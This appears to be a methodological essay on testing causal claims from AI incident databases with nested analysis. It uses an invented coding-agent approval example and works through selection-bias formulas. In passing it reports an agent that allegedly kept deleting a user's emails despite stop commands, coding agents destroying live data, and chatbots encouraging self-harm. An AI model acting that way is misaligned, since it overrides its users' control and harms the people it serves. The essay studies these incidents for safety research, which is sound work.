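# Nested analysis of AI incidents: testing statistical claims from incident databases with within-case process tracing

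## What nested analysis is and what AI incident databases record

Nested analysis is a research design that pairs a statistical test across many cases with close study of a few of the same cases. The political scientist Evan Lieberman proposed it in 2005, mainly for comparing countries. It can also help researchers study AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. Public databases now record thousands of incidents, mostly from news reports, and researchers count the entries to find out what goes wrong and why.

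Incident counts are better for describing trends than for explaining them. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts recorded incidents by cause and type of system, the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. AI systems may have become more reliable, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of incidents grew faster. Since 2022, incidents involving video, voice and image generators have risen steeply, to around half of the total, and a cloned voice used in a scam causes harm when it works properly. If a database held 60 reliability failures among 100 incidents in one year and 90 among 300 a few years later, their share would have halved even though the number of failures had risen by half.

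Rising totals are also hard to interpret. Booth (2026), reporting for TIME, used the AI Incident Database to show that incident reports rose 50% a year between 2022 and 2024, and discussed this rise alongside the spread of AI into ordinary use. Wider use or more journalists covering AI could produce that rise even if every system were as safe as before. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compiles its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* from news coverage, and notes there that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

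Suppose a database holds 420 recorded failures of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. In some of the failures, a person had to approve the agent's actions before it took them. The failures without this approval step more often had serious consequences, so a safety team concludes that its absence made the damage worse. That may be true, but teams that skip approval may also be the ones that give agents unrestricted access to their live systems. In that case, the access caused the damage and an approval step would have changed little. The data fit both explanations, and another thousand records of the same kind would not show which is correct.

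### Lieberman's design

Political scientists kept calling for mixed methods, but few had written down how to mix them. Lieberman's article, *Nested Analysis as a Mixed-Method Strategy for Comparative Research*, describes a way to do so. The researcher begins with a preliminary cross-case test, which Lieberman calls "large-N analysis" (N is the number of cases). The researcher assembles as many cases as the data allow, scores each on the outcome, the suspected cause and the main rival causes, and fits a statistical model.

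The researcher then judges whether the results are robust. This means checking whether the suspected cause's estimated effect keeps roughly its size and direction when a rival cause is added to the model or a few influential cases are dropped. It also means checking whether the model accounts for much of the variation or leaves large errors that nobody can explain. Lieberman sets no numerical threshold for this judgement, so two competent people could disagree about the same output. That is a real weakness of the design, though others can at least see the disagreement.

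The purpose of the case studies depends on whether the researcher finds the statistical results robust. If she finds them robust, she uses case studies to test the model. She examines a few cases, normally ones whose outcome the model predicts well, and checks whether the cause operated there as the theory requires. If she finds the results weak, she uses case studies to build a new model, also examining cases that the old one predicts badly, and then tests the new explanation across cases. Lieberman also gives rules for when to stop the analysis.

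Nested analysis begins with statistics because a researcher who starts with one gripping case doesn't know how ordinary it is. The cross-case test provides that context, along with a list of rival explanations to examine in the case study. Close reading of a case can in turn reveal that it was scored wrongly in the dataset, or that the supposed effect came before the supposed cause. These checks are possible only because each case under study is also a row in the dataset, which is why the design is called nested.

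One of Lieberman's examples is Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), on why states join one another's economic sanctions. Across about a hundred sanctions episodes, Martin found more cooperation where an international institution had called for the sanctions. But institutions may simply endorse sanctions that their members already wanted, so Martin also studied particular episodes closely. In the Falklands conflict of 1982, Britain's partners in the European Community kept up an embargo on Argentina, and Martin traced how their support became part of the bargaining over the Community's budget. The Community gave governments a place to trade one issue against another, which the regression could not have shown. Martin still needed the regression because the Falklands case alone could not have shown that institutions matter in general.

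Lieberman's setting has an advantage over incident research because a list of countries includes those where the outcome of interest did not occur. An incident database omits uneventful cases, such as sessions in which a coding agent worked as intended.

### Dataset rows and causal-process observations

The statistical half of a nested analysis uses a dataset in which each row scores one case on the same fixed list of variables. The process-tracing half uses what David Collier, Henry Brady and Jason Seawright named causal-process observations in *Rethinking Social Inquiry* (2004). These are pieces of information about a single case's setting or the steps that led from cause to outcome.

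*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton 2026), a periodic review of new entries by an editor of the AI Incident Database, lists as Incident 1542 the report that an OpenClaw agent tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, despite commands to stop. OpenClaw is a personal AI agent that acts on its user's accounts. A database row for this incident might record only the date, the type of system, the type of harm and perhaps whether there was human approval. To judge whether an approval step would have mattered, a researcher would also want to know whether the user had told the agent to ask before deleting anything, whether the stop commands reached it while it was running, and what it did next. The answers would be causal-process observations, and a coding scheme drawn up in advance for hundreds of incidents is unlikely to have columns for them.

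By comparing 420 rows, an analyst can work out how often serious consequences followed with and without approval, whether the gap remains among teams that gave their agents equal access, and whether chance could explain it. An analyst can't learn any of this from one incident, however much is known about it. An engineer who swears that she would have caught the bad command may be right, but her testimony doesn't show how often engineers in general catch bad commands.

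A database row records approval and consequences, but not the order of events or how the two were connected. Coding errors are also hard to detect from the row alone. For example, a coder may enter "approval: yes" because company policy required it, when the engineer on duty had switched the approval prompts off weeks earlier. A log file can reveal this error. It might also show the agent asking permission to delete a production database and the engineer granting it within two seconds. For that incident, the log would be strong evidence against the idea that approval protects anyone, regardless of the pattern in the other 419 rows.

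The corresponding danger with causal-process observations is that there are so many of them that someone who has read two hundred pages about one failure will find something that fits a favourite theory. Even an honest reconstruction with no gaps doesn't show whether the incident was typical.

AI incident researchers already do both kinds of work, but mostly separately. The review *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) treats them as separate activities. Its causal analysis of single incidents includes fault trees (diagrams that trace a failure back to the combinations of causes that could have produced it) and a framework for agent incidents that specifies which activity logs an investigator would need. Its aggregate analysis includes searches through whole databases for recurring harms or for patterns in who takes responsibility. *Who is Responsible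 When AI Fails?* (2025), also an aggregate study, derives a taxonomy of incident types and contributing factors from recorded privacy and ethics incidents. The review's account of incident analysis describes no study that tests a cross-incident result within a few of the same incidents.

### Who keeps the records, and what they vouch for

Four public collections matter most for nested analysis of AI incidents. The Responsible AI Collaborative oversees the AI Incident Database, and human editors write its entries. The OECD's monitor is largely automatic; an expert group on AI incidents started it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent project. It began in June 2019 as a private effort to understand reputational risk, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page in a catalogue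 of AI tools. The MIT tracker reclassifies reports from the AI Incident Database and collects none of its own. The company Arcola AI runs the language-model pipeline that does this, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository.

None of these bodies investigates incidents the way an air-accident investigator does. The AI Incident Database is the most explicit about this. Its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor 2026; second version, dated 1 October 2026) states as its governing principle that the database records publicly documented allegations and does not independently adjudicate every factual claim. At least one source must support the essential event. To show how well established a claim is, editors write "allegedly" when a lawsuit is pending and state the claim plainly when a court or regulator has made a formal finding. Atherton and McGregor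 warn researchers that an incident title summarises what sources claim and establishes neither legal liability nor technical cause.

An analyst can easily lose this caution in a spreadsheet, where the cause is entered as a fact and the word "reportedly" remains only in the title. If 300 rows carry the value "no human approval", the analyst has 300 public claims that human approval was missing. Some of those claims came from engineers who were reading the logs, and others came from plaintiffs or from companies with an interest in blaming the user.

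### What counts as an incident

To count as an incident in the AI Incident Database, an event must implicate an AI system and must allegedly have harmed people, property or the environment, or come close to doing so. Editors decide whether a system is implicated by applying a but-for test, judging whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Every record therefore reflects a causal judgement based on published sources, but that judgement is about the AI system as a whole. An editor who concludes that a coding agent wiped a server has no reason to ask whether an approval step would have prevented it, so the test does not support the safety team's claim.

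The guide's rule on near harm is more directly relevant to the claim. An event normally counts as near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the damage. If a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the built-in safeguard has contained the problem and there is usually no incident to record. Similarly, if an approval step is part of the product and an engineer uses it to refuse a disastrous command, the episode will probably never enter the database. This is one of several ways records are filtered before anyone counts them.

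The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. In practice, the hazard category extends well beyond near misses. In early December 2026, the monitor's entries included Elon Musk's warnings in interviews that AI might end humanity, filed as a hazard with "Physical (death)" as the harm type. Another entry covered the Greek prime minister talking to students about deepfakes. Editors of the AI Incident Database would normally leave both out, since their guide excludes forecasts and general warnings with no event behind them.

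AIAAIC records controversies as well as incidents, and it covers automation in general as well as AI. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its definition of an incident requires an event that "becomes public" and that causes or potentially causes harm. A failure that a company kept quiet therefore does not count as an incident.

### How an event becomes an entry

Incidents enter the AI Incident Database when someone submits a report or an editor searches for them, and the editors' searches strongly affect what the database contains. Atherton counts 148 new incident IDs for May, June and July 2026, and puts 25 of them under political and civic influence operations. Going by their titles, 14 of those 25 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. This cluster is partly the result of a search: reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo had prompted Atherton to go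 back through the local press. The previous three months, when Atherton ran concentrated searches of Balkan and other Southeastern European news sources, produced 109 new IDs. Many of the new entries from each period describe events from earlier years, so a chart of IDs by date of entry would mainly reflect the editors' searches.

The OECD's monitor uses an automated pipeline instead of a human editor. As of September 2025, a news platform called Event Registry processed more than 150,000 articles a day and grouped them into events. A small language model discarded AI-related events that seemed irrelevant, and a larger one labelled the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then labelled the individual articles, and if these labels disagreed with the event's label, the event took the most common label among its articles. Finally, another model wrote a title and summary and assigned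 a harm type and severity, all based on three articles chosen by the rank of the outlet in its country. The OECD says it does not verify the claims in the articles.

Unlike human editors, an automated pipeline applies the same rules every day and doesn't go through phases of focusing on one subject, such as Kosovo. This consistency is an advantage for studying trends. But the pipeline's records reflect what the press finds interesting, and nobody goes back to correct for that.

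### Reports, incidents and the size of the collections

A report is a document, such as a news story or a court filing. An incident is the event it describes, and one incident can have several reports. In the AI Incident Database, a later lawsuit or regulator's inquiry normally becomes another report on the existing incident. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) counted over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident. Counting reports instead of incidents therefore measures press attention, and gives a famous failure many times the weight of an obscure one.

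The OECD's monitor, by contrast, adds articles to an event for four days, after which further coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. On 2 December 2026 it listed Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books, more than a year after the company reached it. An analyst who sorts by date will put that harm in the wrong year and may well count it twice.

Even with the boundaries drawn carefully, incidents vary widely in scale. In incident 1477 in the AI Incident Database, scammers reportedly sent a Florida couple a fake picture of their missing puppy and asked for vet's fees. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm wrongly accused families of fraud and many children ended up in foster care, is also an incident. Paeth and colleagues use the scandal to ask whether such a case should have one record or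 one for every family, and they do not claim to have a clear answer. The current guide even allows separate records for a campaign and a single episode within it when both are useful to find, which is sensible for an archive but complicates statistical analysis.

IDs in the AI Incident Database had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. The number of incidents may be slightly lower, because editors retire IDs that duplicate others. The OECD's monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards combined in early December 2026, up from about 17,629 in mid-September. It was adding roughly two dozen entries a day, while the AI Incident Database was adding fewer than two. Most of the gap must come from the databases' different rules for what to include. AIAAIC had more than 1,000 entries, according to an older description reproduced in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*.

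The MIT tracker adds classifications to incidents in the AI Incident Database but no new incidents, so a pattern found in both counts as one finding. In 2024, when the database held over 750 incidents, only 214 had been classified under its main taxonomy of harms and 188 under its main taxonomy of technical causes. Sidhu and colleagues report that no taxonomy yet covers the whole database. The tracker uses a language model to classify every incident, and its developers report that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is reasonable for this purpose, but the model and the experts read the same reports, so when a reporter got the cause wrong, both will tend to get it wrong too. The MIT AI Risk Repository advises treating the patterns as indicative and validating them through further analysis.

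## Turning a pattern in the database into a causal claim that can fail

To validate a pattern in incident data, researchers must first state its proposed cause and what evidence would count against that cause. Most published findings from incident databases don't go this far. They are of four kinds: a rising count, a changing share, an association between a feature of AI systems and the harm they do, and a cause or mechanism that coders have named for each incident.

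### Four kinds of published claim

The simplest pattern is a rising count. In its yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) gives the AI Incident Database's total for 2025 as 362 incidents, up 55% from 233 for 2024. Stanford HAI also charts the OECD's monitor, which peaked at 435 incidents a month in January 2026, and interprets the two databases as showing the same sharp increase. Editors and software only had to decide whether an event was an incident and when it happened, so errors in coding causes can't have affected these totals. But the totals contain no causal information either. The second database also adds less support than it seems to, because both probably draw on much the same news sources, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026).

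The falling share of capability and robustness failures in MIT's tracker from 2021 to 2025 depends on more judgement, because a language model chose the type of risk for each incident. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version of the tool. A version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet first summarised the reports on an incident, listed the harms and chose a risk category. It then rated the severity of each harm from that list alone, because commentary in news reports had contributed to misclassifications. Even so, spot checks suggested that about a fifth of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. MIT's written summary gives the direction of its trends but not their size, so readers can't tell from it how much of the fall is due to growth in other categories, such as fraud and scams.

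For associations, the closest real parallel to the question about approval steps is in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which collected 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents. In 336 of them, a generative AI system itself took the action. Among these 336, real harm followed in 8% of the records involving assistants, 8% for agents that needed approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones.

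Kumar and colleagues rightly decline to treat this pattern as strong evidence for approval. Their registry mixes events in the field with researchers' findings. Across the registry, 179 of the 202 records of real-world attacks and spontaneous failures involved real harm, against 5 of the 285 records of vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations. The approval group contains only two field events, compared with 33 in the fully autonomous group. Agents with an approval step may therefore look safe mainly because researchers supplied nearly all the records about them. One curator assigned the labels, and a second person could see them while checking every record, so the registry has no measure of how well independent coders would agree.

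*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) predicts that higher automation goes with more harm and lists what a credible test would need, including more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation, and experts to code the level of automation. The list also includes a denominator, the population of deployments the incidents came from, which Kumar and colleagues don't have.

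Studies that name a cause for each incident come closest to making a causal claim. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) distinguishes six mechanisms. Harm is intentional when someone builds a system to do harm, misuses an ordinary one or attacks an AI system. It is unintentional when the AI fails, when human oversight fails, or when a system works as designed but does damage in the setting where it is used ("integration harm"). Hoffmann derived the mechanisms from patterns in more than 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had already annotated, and then checked them on a random sample of 200 more. AI failure played a part in 89 of the sampled incidents. In 48, Hoffmann couldn't tell whether someone had built a harmful system or misused a harmless one, since outsiders can rarely identify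 the underlying model.

Hoffmann also concludes, based on examples in which simple, single-purpose systems did harm, that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with model capabilities. These examples show that weak systems can be dangerous, but estimating a correlation requires knowing how often systems at each level of capability do harm relative to how often they are used.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, assigned a single primary "failure mode" to each of 1,331 incidents involving children. The most common, with 398 incidents (30%), was a violation of contextual norms, which roughly means someone used a system where it broke expectations about safety or suitability for children. Malicious use came next with 228, then governance or regulatory noncompliance with 227. Technical failures of the model totaled 196.

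Two members of the team coded each incident by hand. On a sample of 150, their agreement about the failure mode had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers conventionally want an alpha above 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional. Violations of contextual norms and noncompliance, two of the three largest categories, were among the categories the coders found hardest to tell apart.

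Coding only one cause per incident also hides other causes. In 2025 a weapons-detection system at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a reliability failure. They listed the lack of a human confirmation step before the armed response only as a contributing factor, and they don't count contributing factors. A search of the failure-mode column for harm caused by a missing human check would miss this case.

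### How reliable the coding is

Researchers usually judge a language model's coding by how well it agrees with people. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of incidents on which two coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one answer is very common. If two coders agree on 90% of incidents but would agree on 80% by chance, kappa is only 0.5.

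*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to code 9,001 incidents. On a sample of 100, the model agreed closely with a human coder (kappa 0.92). When a smaller Claude model independently coded a tenth of the incidents, the two models agreed closely on the type of risk (0.88 to 0.90) but less consistently on who had deployed the system (0.66 to 0.84).

Mengesha and colleagues used an older and smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to find incidents in which autonomous vehicles injured people. The model agreed with the human raters on whether an incident matched overall (0.69) better than they agreed with one another (0.56). It did much worse on the narrower question of whether the relevant kind of event had occurred, where its agreement with the raters was 0.51, compared with 0.80 among the raters themselves. These figures are rough because there were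 only three raters. GPT-4 Turbo's performance also varied by question in *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), where it matched human labels 87% of the time on what anyone did to repair the harm and 79% of the time on which parties were involved. An analyst therefore needs an accuracy figure for the particular column that the claim depends on, since an overall figure is little help.

Good agreement can't make up for missing information, either. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, accept the criticism that media reports generally lack the technical detail needed to learn why a system failed. Their exception is the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian, where a later study could identify 24 sources of risk because official investigators had published detailed reports. Some coding projects don't even use all the press coverage. Popchanovska,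 Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, represent each of 9,705 database entries by one article.

Disagreement among several models can flag doubtful cases, though it can't catch errors in the reports themselves. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses three language models to classify each of 6,639 incidents and marks an incident as ambiguous when they disagree. People closer to the systems can classify even causes consistently. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 production incidents into four kinds of root cause, and a second round of coding on 31 of them gave a kappa of 0.89. Their categories were broad, and they presumably had better records than news reports provide.

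### Four rival explanations

There are four alternatives to almost any causal claim drawn from these databases. Use of the systems may have grown, reporting may have changed, coding may have changed, or a third factor may have produced both the supposed cause and the outcome.

A simple identity shows how use and reporting affect a count:

recorded incidents = uses × failures per use × recording probability

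The recording probability is the chance that a failure ends up in the database. Only the failure rate per use measures how safe the systems are, and the incident count can rise steeply while that rate falls.

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that this happened with chatbots and self-harm. They put the number of conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm at about 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. Such responses therefore rose by two-thirds, while their share of these conversations fell from 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, which is a big assumption. In their own simulation, the conclusion that use grew while harm per use fell gets a weight of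 only 59%.

Incident databases alone would have given a different impression. Matching entries in the OECD's monitor rose from 8 to 77 over the same two years, mostly because of press coverage and the way the monitor splits it up. After removing duplicates and general articles about the problem, Mengesha and colleagues had one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

Coding can change without anyone intending it. Mylius's tool used whichever version of Claude Sonnet was the latest, and MIT says its developers have kept revising the classifier. If they coded the 2021 incidents with one version and the 2025 incidents with another, the change of version could have produced part of the falling share. Coding every year's incidents with the same version removes that problem, and this is far easier with a model than with a team of people. It doesn't correct for any change in how journalists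 describe the same failures.

The main threat to a causal reading of an association is a third factor related to both variables. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, how an event became public is associated with both the agent's autonomy and whether real harm occurred. Comparing only records that became public in the same way would address this in principle, but the approval group has only two field events, which leaves almost nothing to compare.

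### The approval example

The safety team's claim about coding agents can now have numbers. The example is invented and describes no real database.

| Recorded failures of coding agents | Data destroyed | Data not destroyed | Total | Share destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human approval step | 96 | 144 | 240 | 40% |
| Human approval step | 36 | 144 | 180 | 20% |

The team claims that the missing approval step causes the losses. This is hard to refute, because someone can say of almost any lost database that a person might have saved it. A sharper version is that many of the agents in the top row would not have destroyed data if a person had needed to approve their actions. If the whole gap is causal, approval would have cut the top row's share from 40% to 20%, preventing about 48 of the 96 losses. If the team could read the logs of all 96 and found only five in which a reviewer had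 any chance of spotting the danger, it would have to give up most of the claim.

Hoffmann uses the term "chain of harm" for the series of events between the deployment of an AI system and the harm. To make the claim testable inside a single case, the team can write out that chain and note the trace each step should leave:

1. The agent issues a command that will destroy data, and it has permission to carry the command out. The agent's log should contain the command, and the account settings should show the permission.
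2. The command runs without anyone approving it. The configuration should show approval switched off, and the log should show no request to a person before the command ran.
3. Nobody steps in before the damage is done. Alerts and messages should have timestamps showing when people first noticed.
4. This command destroys the data, which were intact until then. Storage logs or backups should show their condition just beforehand.
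5. A person asked to approve the command would have refused it. The text of the command should make the danger visible, and the same engineers should have refused similar requests elsewhere.

The claim depends most on the fifth step, which is also the hardest to check because it concerns something that didn't happen. The best evidence is what comparable teams do when approval is switched on. If their engineers approve deletions within seconds, an approval requirement would have prevented little. The fifth step also fails if the agent did its damage through a series of commands that each looked harmless. Investigators should decide what each trace would prove before they open any logs.

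The four rival explanations need the same treatment. Growing use would add failures to both rows without changing the percentages, as long as people kept using the agents in the same way. It could produce a gap if most failures without approval came from later years, when people trusted agents with bigger jobs and more valuable data. In that case, the gap should shrink when the team compares failures from the same year and on similar tasks.

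Reporting bias is harder to rule out. A wiped database is more newsworthy than a harmless mistake, which would raise the share of losses in both rows but could not create a gap where none existed. Reporting could explain the gap only if harmless failures were especially likely to go unrecorded when there was no approval step, perhaps because nobody was watching. The team would have to correct for these unrecorded failures before relying on the two percentages.

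The coding may also be circular. A news story might report only that an agent wiped a server before anyone could stop it, and a coder, human or machine, could easily infer from the loss that nobody had to approve the command. Some of the 96 losses would then be in the top row because of the very outcome that the approval coding is supposed to help explain. An easy check is to have someone recode the approval column from a description of how the agent was set up, with the outcome removed and "unknown" allowed as an answer. If the gap narrows, the original coders' assumptions probably produced part of it.

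The most worrying third factor is still access to live systems, which teams that don't require approval may also allow. An agent confined to a test copy can't destroy live data whether or not anyone approves its commands. If access explains the losses, the gap between agents with and without an approval step should disappear among agents with equal access. In cases where an agent had both open access and an approval step, the logs should also show engineers approving the destructive commands, which would be surprising if approval protected the data.

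## Testing the claim across incidents when only failures are recorded

The simplest cross-case test for the 420 coding-agent failures is an odds ratio, which divides the odds of data loss without an approval step by the odds with one. The odds are 96 to 144 without approval and 36 to 144 with it, so the odds ratio is 2.67. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/96 + 1/144 + 1/36 + 1/144), or about 0.23, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 4.2. That interval assumes the failures are independent, which is doubtful if many of them involved the same model or product. It also accounts only for chance, and a larger worry is that these 420 failures may not resemble the unrecorded ones.

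Lieberman could largely ignore selection bias in the large-N analysis (LNA), the cross-case test in a nested analysis. He wrote that "problems of selection bias do not apply in the LNA component".

Selection bias arises when a case's chance of entering the sample depends on the outcome the researcher wants to explain. Someone who studies only countries that had revolutions may find that peasants were poor in all of them, and miss the countries where peasants were just as poor but no revolution occurred. A dataset of every country avoids this problem because no one selects which countries to include. It may still have gaps, but they are visible, since a country whose government published no income figures is still listed, with the income field blank.

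A list of sanctions episodes, such as the one Martin used, is incomplete because a threat that worked quietly may leave no episode to list. Incident databases are much less complete. They leave out nearly everything that went well and an unknown number of failures, and they have no blank entries to mark the missing cases.

### Six filters between a failure and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass through to appear in a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. Any of them could exclude failures with an approval step at a different rate from failures without one.

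Someone must notice harm before it can be recorded, so sudden damage is more likely to be recorded than slow damage. A deleted production database can take a website down in minutes, while an agent that corrupts one customer record in a thousand may go unnoticed for months. Teams that require a person to approve the agent's commands may also notice more of its harmless mistakes.

People must then attribute the harm to AI. They will probably blame an agent that wipes a server on its own, but if an engineer clicked "approve" first, they may call it human error, in which case the loss won't count as an AI incident.

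Someone must also record the incident, and the record must survive. Companies differ in how much they log, and an agent that destroys a server may destroy the log of its own commands too. Missing logs could hide some of the worst losses among agents that ran without approval.

Whether a company discloses an incident depends on its incentives. A company whose own engineer approved a deletion has an extra reason not to disclose it, whereas a company that can blame a vendor's product may be glad to. Legal duties have done little to change this. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law require some incident reports but don't require anyone to publish them.

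The report must then enter the database. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database, of which 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932. Most contributors seem to submit articles they happen to come across, so what a small group reads strongly affects which incidents are recorded. News-based databases also over-represent dramatic events reported in English.

Finally, the event must fall within the database's scope. Under the AI Incident Database's rule on near harm, a command stopped by a built-in approval step usually does not qualify. These events are failures with approval and no data loss, so excluding them makes approval look less protective than it is.

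These biases multiply because an event has to pass every filter. Suppose losses without an approval step pass each filter 92% of the time and losses with one pass 78% of the time. After six filters, about 61% of the losses without an approval step remain, compared with 22.5% of those with one. A modest difference at each filter therefore makes losses without an approval step nearly three times as likely to enter the database.

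The probability that an incident is recorded also varies greatly between kinds of harm. Mengesha and colleagues expect it to be high when a regulator investigates a fatal autonomous-vehicle crash. They expect it to be low when a credit-scoring model penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language, and its owner replaces the model before anyone has pointed out the pattern. They estimate that there were 4 million harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm in 2025, but they found only six individual cases when they searched the AI Incident Database. Most of those conversations presumably did not end in physical harm, which is what usually gets a case into the news.

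### Missing successes and unrecorded failures

The database would lack successful sessions even if it recorded every failure. An analyst could then learn how often failures with and without approval led to data loss, but not how often either kind of agent failed.

Recording only failures can hide a real benefit of approval. Suppose teams run 100,000 sessions with approval and 100,000 without it. The agents without approval fail 1,600 times and destroy data in 160 of those failures. Approval halves both numbers, to 800 and 80, yet 10% of failures lead to data loss in each group, so the odds ratio is 1. If reviewers instead caught only harmless mistakes, the approval group would have 800 failures and still 160 losses. Its share of failures leading to loss would be 20%, and approval would look dangerous even though it had not changed the number of losses.

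*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* breaks expected loss down into the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the average severity of the harm. Recorded failures are evidence about the second quantity. The model assumes that automation does not affect the probability of a failure, but the paper notes that highly automated systems might be tested more, or might make so many decisions that they encounter more unusual situations.

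The safety team can avoid the problem of missing successes by limiting its claim to failures, as in "Once an agent has failed, an approval step makes data loss less likely." But the team then needs a representative sample of failures, and the filters may have made the recorded ones unrepresentative.

### What unequal recording does to the odds ratio

The effect of unrecorded failures on the odds ratio has an exact formula. Let s be the recording probability for one kind of failure. Its first index is 1 without an approval step and 0 with one, and its second index is 1 if data were lost and 0 if not. Then:

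observed odds ratio = true odds ratio × (s₁₁ × s₀₀) / (s₁₀ × s₀₁)

This follows because each recorded count is, on average, the true count times its recording probability. The fraction on the right is the selection factor. If it equals 1, the observed odds ratio is correct on average, no matter how many failures go unrecorded.

In the approval example, selection alone could have produced the whole pattern. Suppose each group really had 1,600 failures and 160 losses, so approval made no difference.

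| Kind of failure | True number | Recording probability | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval step, data destroyed | 160 | 60% | 96 |
| No approval step, data not destroyed | 1,440 | 10% | 144 |
| Approval step, data destroyed | 160 | 22.5% | 36 |
| Approval step, data not destroyed | 1,440 | 10% | 144 |

The recorded numbers match those in the safety team's database exactly. The selection factor is (0.60 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.225), or 2.67, and the true odds ratio is 1. Collecting more records in the same way would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the estimate.

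The odds ratio is distorted when the advantage that losses have over harmless failures in entering the database differs between failures with and without approval. In the table, a loss is six times as likely as a harmless failure to be recorded when there was no approval, but only 2.25 times as likely when there was. Such a difference is plausible because a loss caused by an AI acting without approval is more newsworthy than one an engineer approved. Heavy under-recording alone does not distort the odds ratio. If losses are six times as likely as harmless failures to be recorded in both groups, the factor is 1. It is also 1 if failures without approval are twice as likely to be recorded whatever their outcome, or if both tendencies are present and their effects simply multiply.

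This is also a reason to use the odds ratio instead of comparing percentages. Suppose the true shares of failures that led to losses were 20% in one group and 10% in the other, and the database recorded 60% of losses and 10% of harmless failures in both groups. The recorded shares would be 60% and 40%, so their ratio would fall from 2 to 1.5, but the odds ratio would be 2.25 in both the true and the recorded data.

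The bias can also run the other way. If the rule on near harm halves s₀₀, the selection factor halves as well, and the database will understate any protection that approval provides. The team can't assume that its estimate is too high, but it can calculate how much selection it would take to undermine its conclusion. A selection factor of 1.5 would give a true odds ratio of about 1.8, a factor of 2 would give 1.3, and a factor of 0.5 would give 5.3. A factor of about 1.7 would bring the lower end of the confidence interval down to 1.

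Adding rival causes to a statistical model doesn't remove this bias. If the team compares only agents with equal access to live systems, the same formula applies within each comparison, using that comparison's four recording probabilities.

### Cellphones and violence

Research on armed conflict offers the closest precedent in political science. In 2013, Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach published evidence that cellphone coverage increased violence in Africa, perhaps because phones help armed groups coordinate. Their data on violence came from media reports. But witnesses and journalists use phones too, so cellphone coverage might have increased the reporting of attacks rather than the number of attacks.

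Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, tested this possibility in Afghanistan, where a military dataset contained almost all insurgent attacks. Weidmann coded which attacks had appeared in the international news and found that those in areas with cellphone coverage were more likely to be reported. In the news data, cellphone coverage appeared to increase violence, but according to Weidmann's 2015 summary of the article, an analyst using the military data would have found no effect. The article's abstract makes a weaker claim, attributing the apparent effect "partly" to higher reporting rates.

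Few researchers have a military archive to compare with their news reports, so Weidmann also proposed a test that needs only the media data. News organisations will probably report an attack that kills twenty people whether or not the area had cellphone coverage. If selective reporting explains an apparent effect, the effect should therefore be smaller for more severe attacks, as it was in the African data.

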